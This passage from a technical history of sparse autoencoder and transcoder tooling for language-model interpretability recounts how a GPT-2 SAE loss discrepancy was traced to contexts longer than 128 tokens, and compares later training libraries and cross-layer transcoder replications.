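| Layer 1: features alive | 83.4% | 54% | 46% |
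| Layer 7: loss with reconstruction | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |
| Layer 7: L0 | 57.3 | 65.4 | 59.2 |
| Layer 7: variance explained | 93.1% | 82% | 86% |
| Layer 7: features alive | 100% | 95% | 96% |

GPT-2 Small's normal loss of 3.3 is equivalent to choosing between 27 equally likely tokens. Inserting the layer 1 SAE raised that number to 28 in Bloom's measurement and to more than 600 in Marks's second measurement, which would make the SAE useless. L0 was nearly the same in both, so a researcher who checked only sparsity would have missed the difference.

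Marks called the disagreement over loss "a bit alarming". Either Bloom had a bug that made the loss look too low or Marks had one that made it look too high, and Marks thought these equally likely. His figures for reconstruction error were poor, which made a high loss plausible. He also expected errors to do more damage in the residual stream than in an MLP's output.

### Ruling out the suspects

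Marks first guessed that Bloom had included the padding added to short texts in his average loss. A model can predict padding almost perfectly, so this would lower the average. If half the tokens were padding with a loss of zero, a loss of 6.6 on the real text would average out to 3.3. Bloom replied that he didn't use much padding, though his sentence is missing a word.

Bloom first suspected that he had used too few tokens. He had reported the loss from a small batch at the end of training, which could have been low by chance. He ran the evaluation again on more batches and the loss stayed low. He also generated text from GPT-2 with an SAE in place, and it seemed about as good as usual. That check could have exposed the real problem only if the generated texts ran past 128 tokens, and he didn't give their length.

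He now put the chance of a simple bug at 80%. He thought the most likely one was that Marks had read the activations from the wrong place. The SAEs expect the residual stream from just before a layer, so taking it from just after the layer would give them the wrong vectors. But Marks had already checked that his activations from nnsight matched those from TransformerLens, and the similar L0 values also made this explanation less likely.

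Another possible explanation was the dataset, so Marks reran the evaluation on OpenWebText. His reconstruction errors improved, but the loss got slightly worse in both layers.

Marks then proposed two checks. First, Bloom would compute the loss after putting the original activations back into the model, without an SAE. If the result wasn't the normal 3.3, the loss code had a mistake. Second, Bloom would score Marks's SAEs with his own code. If Bloom's scores were much better than Marks's, the two codebases were computing the loss differently. If they were much worse, something was probably going wrong when an SAE was moved from one codebase to the other.

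Bloom tried the second check, and one of Marks's SAEs did very badly in his code at first. He concluded that Marks's SAEs did not subtract the decoder bias before encoding, and when he cancelled the subtraction in his own code, the scores became reasonable. Marks pointed to the line in dictionary_learning that subtracts it. He suspected that Bloom had called `dictionary.encoder`, which only multiplies by the encoder matrix and adds the encoder bias, instead of `dictionary.encode`, which also subtracts the decoder bias and applies the ReLU. Bloom then tested all of Marks's residual-stream SAEs, found that his fix helped only some of them, and withdrew the explanation, saying he had been "way too hasty".

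### Logan Riggs's answer

Logan Riggs, who had co-written the June 2023 replications as Logan Smith, loaded Bloom's SAEs and got scores similar to Bloom's. He then found that the SAEs did much worse beyond the 128th token. Bloom had not evaluated them past that point, while Marks had used texts of any length. When Marks limited his evaluation to 128 tokens, he reproduced Bloom's results.

So neither codebase had a bug in its loss calculation. Marks was torn about which number to report. The SAEs did well on the task they were trained for, but he warned that for anyone who plugged them into GPT-2 and ran it on ordinary text, "things will go off the rails pretty quickly". He suggested reporting the rise in loss both at the training length and on texts of any length.

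Marks's own SAE for the residual stream after layer 1 of Pythia-70M did not have this problem. He offered two guesses about why.

One difference was in how the language models encode position. GPT-2 adds learned position vectors to the token embeddings, which puts them in the residual stream. An SAE trained on 128-token texts is never trained on the vector for position 500, so it has no features for it. Pythia uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares and add nothing to the residual stream. A commenter found the difference unsurprising, because the inventors of rotary embeddings had wanted models to handle long texts better.

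The other guess was that training on texts of varying length had helped. This seems weaker, since Marks's SAEs were also trained only on texts of at most 128 tokens. The same commenter thought the problem came from combining learned position vectors with short training texts, and that changing either would solve it.

Marks's numbers fit the position explanation fairly well. The damage was much greater at layer 1 than at layer 7, and the residual stream before layer 1 is still close to the sum of the token and position embeddings. But Bloom had noticed that the number of active features sometimes rises as a text goes on, so late tokens may be harder to reconstruct sparsely in any model. In a later comment, collected in *All of Joseph Bloom's Comments + Replies*, he suggested that the encoder can no longer tell features from noise when activations fall outside its training range. He expected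 positional features to be part of the cause but would have been surprised if they were most of it.

Evan Anders (2024) followed up later that month in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*. He had first checked only positions that were powers of two, and everything above 128 looked terrible. On Riggs's advice, he then checked every position and found that the loss stayed fairly low up to about 200 tokens. The failure is therefore more gradual than a sudden break at token 129, as expected if neighbouring positions have similar vectors.

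None of this distinguishes between the two guesses. One could do so by training SAEs on GPT-2 with Marks's mixture of lengths and on Pythia with Bloom's fixed 128 tokens, then scoring all of them on long texts. Bloom said he would start runs with longer texts, which would test the commenter's proposed fix but not Marks's second guess.

### Differences that did not matter

**Variance explained.** The usual formula is:

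1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

Here μ is the average activation and the sums run over tokens. Marks noticed that Bloom's code left out μ and divided by Σ‖x‖². Suppose the activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the SAE reconstructs them as (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5). The average is (10, 0), so the squared deviations from it add up to 2. The squared errors add up to 0.5, so the SAE explains 75% of the variance. Without subtracting the average, the denominator is 202 and the score is 99.8%. Even an SAE that output (10, 0) every time, and so explained none of the variance, would score 99%.

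Bloom agreed that this was a mistake, but his results barely changed when he recalculated them with the mean subtracted. Something else, probably the longer texts, must therefore have caused the gaps of 3 to 11 percentage points between his figures and Marks's.

**Mean squared error.** Bloom's errors were on a different scale from Marks's because Bloom's code divided them by a measure of the activations' size. Both also averaged their errors over dimensions, so Marks's error of 0.069 for layer 1 corresponds to a total squared error of about 53, or a reconstruction about 7 units away from the activation. He concluded from this that people should perhaps report only variance explained.

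Marks counted a feature as alive if it fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. Bloom objected that many features fire on fewer than one token in 1,000, so the sample was far too small. If tokens were independent, a batch of that size would miss a feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens 44% of the time, and one that fires once in 100,000 tokens 92% of the time. Marks had already said that his figure was probably an underestimate and Bloom's was correct.

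### Is a rise of 0.3 in loss small?

Even at 128 tokens, one SAE raised GPT-2's loss from 3.3 to as much as 3.57. The loss-recovered score can still be high after such an increase. If deleting the activations raised the loss to 10, for example, the SAE would recover 96%. The commenter who objected to Bloom's "pretty good" compared the increase with the gap in loss between Pythia models of 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, which made it look large.

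The reader who pointed out that the two losses weren't directly comparable still thought the commenter was probably right. As a fairer test, the reader suggested inserting SAEs into GPT-2 Medium or Large and checking whether the result was worse than the next smaller GPT-2 without SAEs. Bloom's SAEs could not be tested this way because they were trained on GPT-2 Small, the smallest model in the family.

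Bloom had not tried several SAEs at once, though he had seen that an error introduced at one layer spread to later ones. It bothered him "quite a bit" that SAEs did not recover performance better. He wanted researchers to train many SAEs on the same model and check that they agreed, as biologists sequence the same DNA repeatedly.

Commenters then debated whether the loss mattered. One argued that explaining a narrow task, or using SAEs to monitor or steer a model, does not require the whole model to keep its full performance. The objector replied that good results on narrow data prove little. One direction can perfectly describe the activation on a single token, but that "explanation" will fail on anything else. A network presumably has a limited number of general algorithms, so if its features fit together only on one task at a time, they are probably not the ones it computes with.

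The defender answered that work on narrow tasks often does generalise and that large models might really be collections of "a huge number of dumb heuristics", but conceded that both positions were hand-wavy. Riggs's finding gives the objector some support, since the SAEs looked good on 128-token texts and failed on longer texts of the same kind. But if unfamiliar position vectors are the cause, the failure may be due more to the choice of training texts than to the features not being real.

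Others suggested where the lost performance might come from. One commenter recalled an earlier experiment on a single layer of GPT-2 Small in which most examples were barely affected and a few were affected much more. Bloom thought that weakly active features might matter when a model has to make fine distinctions. An attention head he had looked at still attended to "Mary" rather than "John" when he kept only the three strongest SAE features, but he had to keep more when he replaced John with Martha. However, a commenter working with Nanda had found that an SAE with an L0 of 50, cut down to its ten strongest features per prompt, beat an SAE with an L0 of 10 on their task.

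Another suggestion was that the L1 penalty made the reconstructions too short. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (March 2024) reports evidence against this as the main cause. At every layer of the model, the SAE reconstruction raised the loss 2 to 4.5 times as much as a random point at the same distance from the true activation, and the reconstruction's shorter length did not account for the difference. The size of the reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to how much it raises the loss, which is another reason to report the loss itself.

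### What the libraries report now

The developers of both libraries now share a set of tests. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), including Bloom and Marks, combine eight measures of SAE quality. They argue that most earlier work relied on indirect scores whose practical relevance was unclear.

Variance explained has remained a source of confusion. Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that SAELens and SAEBench divide the squared error by the variation separately for each token, then average the ratios. The usual formula divides the total squared error by the total variation. Suppose two activations have squared distances from the mean of 100 and 4, and squared errors of 10 and 2. The usual formula gives 1 − 12/104, or 88%. The SAELens formula gives 1 − (0.1 + 0.5)/2, or 70%, because it gives more weight to activations close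 to the mean. Across SAEs for a single layer, the results of the two formulas were roughly proportional, so comparisons within that layer mostly still hold.

Heimersheim discovered this after making the error himself. He had compared SAEs with K-means clustering, which assigns each activation to one of a fixed number of groups. He first reported in *StefanHex's Shortform* that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with an L0 above 100 could match. But he had used different formulas for the clusters and the SAEs, which made a large difference. He had also forgotten to subtract the mean, as Bloom had, though he reported that this barely mattered. After the corrections, clustering explained 72–87%, about as much as standard SAEs and less than better SAEs. He was discussing a change to the formula with SAEBench's developers, and expected SAELens would probably need the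 same change.

In the copy of dictionary_learning that Pach and colleagues published in 2025, the evaluation script no longer averages the error over dimensions.

Marks's suggestion of scoring SAEs at two text lengths seems to have had less effect. According to Heimersheim, the SAEBench scores on Neuronpedia that he used for Pythia-70M came from 128-token texts. An SAE that broke down at token 300 would still score well on those short texts.

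## What did later training packages keep from the first scripts?

Later packages mostly kept the design of the early SAEs but replaced much of the training recipe. Their developers largely dropped resampling and 128-token texts, and often the L1 penalty too. Only some packages took code or design directly from Bloom's or Marks's scripts. Others followed published recipes, which sometimes included the same choices.

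### OpenAI's code and sparsify

OpenAI released training code in 2024 with Gao and colleagues' paper on TopK SAEs, which Anthropic had not done with its 2023 paper. OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* repository contains the SAE model, a training script, a feature viewer and a set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small. The code appears to be independent of the outside scripts, and the visible link is an example that uses TransformerLens. The recipe was OpenAI's own, but it kept two of Anthropic's 2023 choices, the subtracted decoder bias and decoder vectors of length 1, so anyone who copied OpenAI instead still got both.

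*Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes EleutherAI's library, sparsify, as roughly following the work of Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. It presents sparsify as a lean alternative to libraries such as SAELens, with few options. EleutherAI does not plan to support the L1 penalty because it believes TopK gives a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The library also sets the learning rate automatically, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of features, so a dictionary four times as large trains at half the learning rate.

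sparsify runs the language model during training and never saves activations to disk. EleutherAI also presents this as a contrast with SAELens, but it overstates the difference, since SAELens can also collect activations during training. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) cites SAELens as an example of this approach.

The bigger difference is in the shuffling. In EleutherAI's example for Llama 3 8B, each graphics card processes one text of 2,048 tokens at a time and adds up the gradients from eight texts before updating the SAE. On one card, each update therefore uses 16,384 activations from eight texts. With eight cards, an update would draw on 64 texts, whereas Conmy's buffer mixed about 3,000 texts into a batch of 4,096 activations. EleutherAI describes no buffer for shuffling tokens from different texts, though Conmy's later work found shuffling important for texts of this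 length.

FAR AI, an AI safety non-profit, has a copy of an earlier sparsify README. In it, EleutherAI had marked OpenAI's auxiliary loss for dead features as done. Saving activations was still on the to-do list and remained there in version 1.3.0.

### OpenMOSS and Apollo Research

The OpenMOSS interpretability team, which made Llama Scope, most clearly acknowledges drawing on the first scripts. Its developers write on the page for *Llamascopium*, the library formerly called Language-Model-SAEs, that their pipeline is "highly inspired by the mats_sae_training project (now known as SAELens)" in its configuration and some training details. They credit Bloom's project with the design but don't call their library a fork, so it is best described as modelled on his scripts.

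The team announced its first SAE work, on a small model that plays the board game Othello, on 19 February 2024. That was 17 days after Bloom released his GPT-2 SAEs and well before SAELens was a package. Llamascopium can load SAEs saved in SAELens' format and convert its own ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs to that format.

Apollo Research's library has a different origin. It accompanied *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), whose authors worried that an ordinary SAE may learn the structure of its dataset rather than what the language model computes. Their remedy was to change what the SAE has to preserve. The *e2e_sae* library offers three kinds of training, all with a sparsity penalty:

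- **Local** training minimises the error in the activation, as the early scripts did.
- **End-to-end** training instead minimises the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction.
- **End-to-end training with downstream reconstruction** also penalises errors in the activations of later layers.

The paper reports that end-to-end SAEs explain more of the model's performance with fewer features in total. The developers don't name any earlier code that the library was based on. In its announcement, Apollo Research thanks Bloom and Lin for supporting the SAEs on Neuronpedia and Lin for automated interpretability tools, but thanks neither of them for training code. Dan Braun, who maintains this public training library, also co-wrote Conjecture's 2022 report, whose method outsiders had to rebuild without the original code.

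### From text to images

Bloom's code was adapted to vision models within three months. In April 2024, Hugo Fry trained an SAE on the vision transformer in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. His repository, mats_sae_training_for_ViTs, is named after Bloom's, with the new kind of model added, so there is little doubt about where the code came from. The SAE needs few changes because a vision transformer computes a vector for each patch of an image, much as a language model does for each token. The code that loads the data, runs the model and displays the strongest examples has to change much more.

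dictionary_learning spread in a similar way. In the *sae for vlm* repository, Pach and colleagues' copy of the library sits next to new scripts for CLIP and other image models, and for finding the images that activate a feature most.

NVIDIA's *Sparse Autoencoders for Model Interpretability* is a general SAE package that its developers have applied to CodonFM, a model of genetic sequences. The package is an early release, and it is unclear whether its developers started from any of the earlier code.

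### Which choices survived

The table compares later packages with the scripts of 2023 and early 2024. Those scripts typically used a large shuffled buffer, a subtracted decoder bias, decoder vectors of length 1, resampling or ghost gradients, 128-token texts, and 8 to 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. CLT-Forge, by Draye and colleagues, trains a related kind of network, described below. A dash means the package's documentation does not settle that choice.

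| | Buffer | Decoder bias | Decoder norm | Dead features | 128-token context | Default expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | — | Kept | Kept | Changed: auxiliary loss | Changed: 64 tokens | — |
| sparsify 1.3.0 | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Changed: auxiliary loss | Changed: 2,048 tokens in examples | Kept: 32 in released SAEs |
| Llamascopium 2.0.0b34 | Kept, but much smaller | Changed: only added at the end | Changed: any length | Changed: starting weights | Changed: up to 1,024 tokens in Llama Scope | Kept: 8 in the main example |
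| e2e_sae | Dropped for end-to-end training | — | Kept | — | — | — |
| CLT-Forge | Changed: stored on disk or computed during training | Changed: only added at the end | Changed: any length | Changed: Anthropic's 2025 advice | — | Kept: 32 in the main run |

The entries for Llamascopium's decoder come from the settings of its 2024 Llama Scope SAEs. Few of the packages set a default expansion factor, so the last column mostly gives the value from an example or a released SAE.

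The packages fall into two groups in the decoder bias and decoder norm columns. Those that follow OpenAI still use Anthropic's 2023 design, while those that follow Anthropic's April 2024 recipe or its later notes do not. Both designs are still in use. In a guide to SAE training updated in November 2025, Stevens still advised subtracting the decoder bias and fixing the decoder vectors at length 1. The references he recommends most highly are by OpenAI and Google, not Anthropic.

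Methods for handling dead features have changed the most, and developers have started to look for causes specific to each part of the model. In August 2025, the OpenMOSS team traced many dead features in SAEs for attention outputs to the fact that these outputs vary mainly within a small subspace. A feature initialized in a random direction points mostly outside that subspace, so the team proposed initializing features inside it.

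The main training example in OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* documentation trains a TopK SAE with 6,144 features on 800 million tokens. That is about 130,000 tokens per feature, close to the 120,000 in Nanda's early run. But the example's buffer holds only four batches, or 16,384 activations, 1/32 as many as Conmy's.

The example also contains two mistakes that could make its recipe hard to copy. The text describes an SAE for layer 5, but the code reads layer 6. The warm-up for the number of active features goes from 50 to 50, so it has no effect.

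### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

Outsiders also rebuilt Anthropic's later methods from written descriptions. After Anthropic described crosscoders in 2024, outsiders trained one to compare the base and chat-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2 2B. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports an L0 of 81, 77% explained variance and 95% loss recovered for a crosscoder with 16,384 features trained on 400 million tokens. As expected, the replicators found that features shared by the two models had very similar decoder vectors in both. They also released their code.

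The larger case is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Anthropic introduced in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). A transcoder, which Marks and Mueller had called an "MLP stretcher", predicts an MLP's output from its input. In a CLT, the features of one layer help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

z_ℓ = σ(W_enc^ℓ h_ℓ + b_enc^ℓ)

m̂_ℓ′ = Σ_{ℓ≤ℓ′} W_dec^{ℓ→ℓ′} z_ℓ + b_dec^ℓ′

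Here h_ℓ is the MLP input at layer ℓ, z_ℓ is the list of feature values, σ is a function that sets most of them to zero, and m̂_ℓ′ is the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ′. The encoder does not subtract the decoder bias. Doing so would make little sense, because the bias describes a typical MLP output while the encoder takes an MLP input.

CLTs are designed for building attribution graphs, which trace how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the model's prediction. A concept that persists through several layers can be one feature in a CLT, whereas separate per-layer transcoders may each need their own copy. This makes the graphs smaller, but the CLT is very large because each layer's features need a decoder for that layer and every later one. A 12-layer model needs 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 decoder matrices instead of 12.

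### What Anthropic released and who rebuilt the rest

As in 2023, Anthropic published a detailed method and a way to view the results, but not the training code. It put the software for displaying attribution graphs online, and people in its fellows programme then released Circuit Tracer, a library that computes the graphs. Circuit Tracer at first used transcoders trained separately for each layer, including some from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, and later added support for CLTs. Draye and colleagues note that labs such as Anthropic do not release their training frameworks, so researchers who wanted a new CLT still had to write a trainer or find one.

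Several groups wrote one:

- Goodfire trained CLTs internally and rebuilt the algorithms that construct and prune the graphs.
- EleutherAI made a fork of sparsify called CLT-Training, which kept sparsify's practice of computing activations during training and focused on TopK. This is a direct line from one generation of packages to the next.
- Decode Research's *decode clt* trains mainly with BatchTopK and then converts the result to JumpReLU. It can use saved activations or stream them from a server.
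- *crosslayer transcoder* is a smaller project. Its example configurations include a TopK CLT with 240,000 features that uses an auxiliary loss against dead features.
- Draye and colleagues wrote CLT-Forge, which also handles the automated descriptions of features and the display of graphs.

CLT-Forge takes its weight initialization and much of its training advice from Anthropic's January 2025 notes. It also rescales activations by a factor estimated from the first few batches, a step that Draye and colleagues compare with SAELens. Otherwise, it has little connection to Bloom's scripts.

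CLT-Forge also returns to Anthropic's original practice of storing activations. Training a CLT requires the input and output of every MLP at once, which takes a lot of storage. Draye and colleagues report that compression cut the activations for a run of 300 million tokens on Llama-3.2-1B from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Part of the saving comes from rounding each number to 8 bits, which introduced a 12.5% reconstruction error. But the largest compression ratio they report is 3.6, which would leave about 5.6 terabytes.

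### How the rebuilt transcoders compared

The most direct replication is Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Goodfire trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small with 49,152 features for each of the 12 layers, or 589,824 in total. Including its 78 decoder matrices, the CLT has about 3.4 billion weights, roughly 27 times as many as GPT-2 Small. Goodfire trained it on 100 million tokens of web text and, for simplicity, used ReLU instead of Anthropic's JumpReLU.

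Goodfire's best CLT for GPT-2 Small had an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%. Token accuracy measures how often a model that uses the CLT's predictions in place of its own MLP outputs still gives the original model's most likely next token. Goodfire called this consistent with Anthropic's results, in which the largest CLT for an 18-layer model matched the original about half the time. The two results show that the method transfers, but not that Goodfire's CLT is better, because the underlying models differ and GPT-2 Small should be easier to imitate.

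Goodfire then tested whether the CLT would recover a mechanism that researchers already understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should predict a two-digit number above 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had shown in 2023 that particular MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire built a graph for this one prompt, picked the features with the most influence on the prediction, and varied the year.

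Several features clearly had to do with large numbers. One in layer 8 responded to later years in lists of dates, even one written in Roman numerals. But it promoted numbers above 60 regardless of the starting year, so it would still promote 62 after 1790. Another feature worked only for starting years between 6 and 14, and promoted numbers from about 10 to 30. Goodfire also found features that depended on whether a number was odd or even, which has no obvious use in this task.

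The CLT therefore recovered relevant features without any guidance, but the mechanism they suggest differs from the one found in the neurons. This may be partly because Goodfire selected its features using 1711, which favours features specialised in numbers near 11. A different starting year would probably have selected others. Sparse training also favours narrow features, so it is hard to tell how much of this specialisation comes from GPT-2 itself.

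Replicators had much closer contact with Anthropic in 2025 than in 2023. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Decode Research and Google DeepMind published a joint post, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced the post and linked to open CLTs and a training repository.

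The joint post reports that the replications reproduced many of Anthropic's findings. On Gemma-2 2B, for example, a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". Other paths went directly from Dallas to Austin, skipping the intermediate step. However, parts of the graphs were uninterpretable, and sometimes the errors were too large for the important steps to be traced.

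The post also includes a controlled comparison of several designs, which no outside group did for Anthropic's first SAE paper. Each design was trained on GPT-2 with 100 million tokens and had roughly the same number of weights. A single-layer transcoder had 131,072 features, and a CLT had 32,768 per layer. The researchers scored each design on 260 prompts using the replacement score, the share of influence from input to output that flows through features instead of errors.

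CLTs generally scored higher than separate transcoders, but not dramatically. JumpReLU worked best for CLTs but needed careful tuning, and TopK was a solid alternative. Training the transcoders further to match the model's predictions reduced the KL divergence but did not improve the replacement score. End-to-end training therefore doesn't necessarily give better graphs, even though it had helped Apollo's SAEs on Apollo's own measures.

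Dead features also recurred. Lindsey and colleagues found that badly chosen settings could produce many of them, and that TopK tended to as well. Anthropic's pre-act loss helped, but it could make results look better than they were by keeping alive features that contributed little.

CLT-Forge's results are similar to the earlier ones. On GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, Draye and colleagues report explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8 and replacement scores of about 0.8. They trained the Llama CLT, with 65,536 features for each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. They believe theirs is the first open-source implementation to train a CLT on a model of this size. That looks doubtful, since the joint post had included CLT results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model seven months earlier, and EleutherAI's training code was public.

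One choice from the 2024 recipe became ambiguous in the move to CLTs. Anthropic's penalty multiplies a feature's value by the length of its decoder vector, but a CLT feature has a decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Suppose a feature writes to four layers with vectors of length 0.5 each. Joining them into one vector gives a length of 1, while adding the four lengths gives 2. Hansen, who trained CLTs for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, tried adding the lengths and saw little change in how evenly the active features were spread across layers, but the lengths varied more, which made another setting in the penalty harder to choose.
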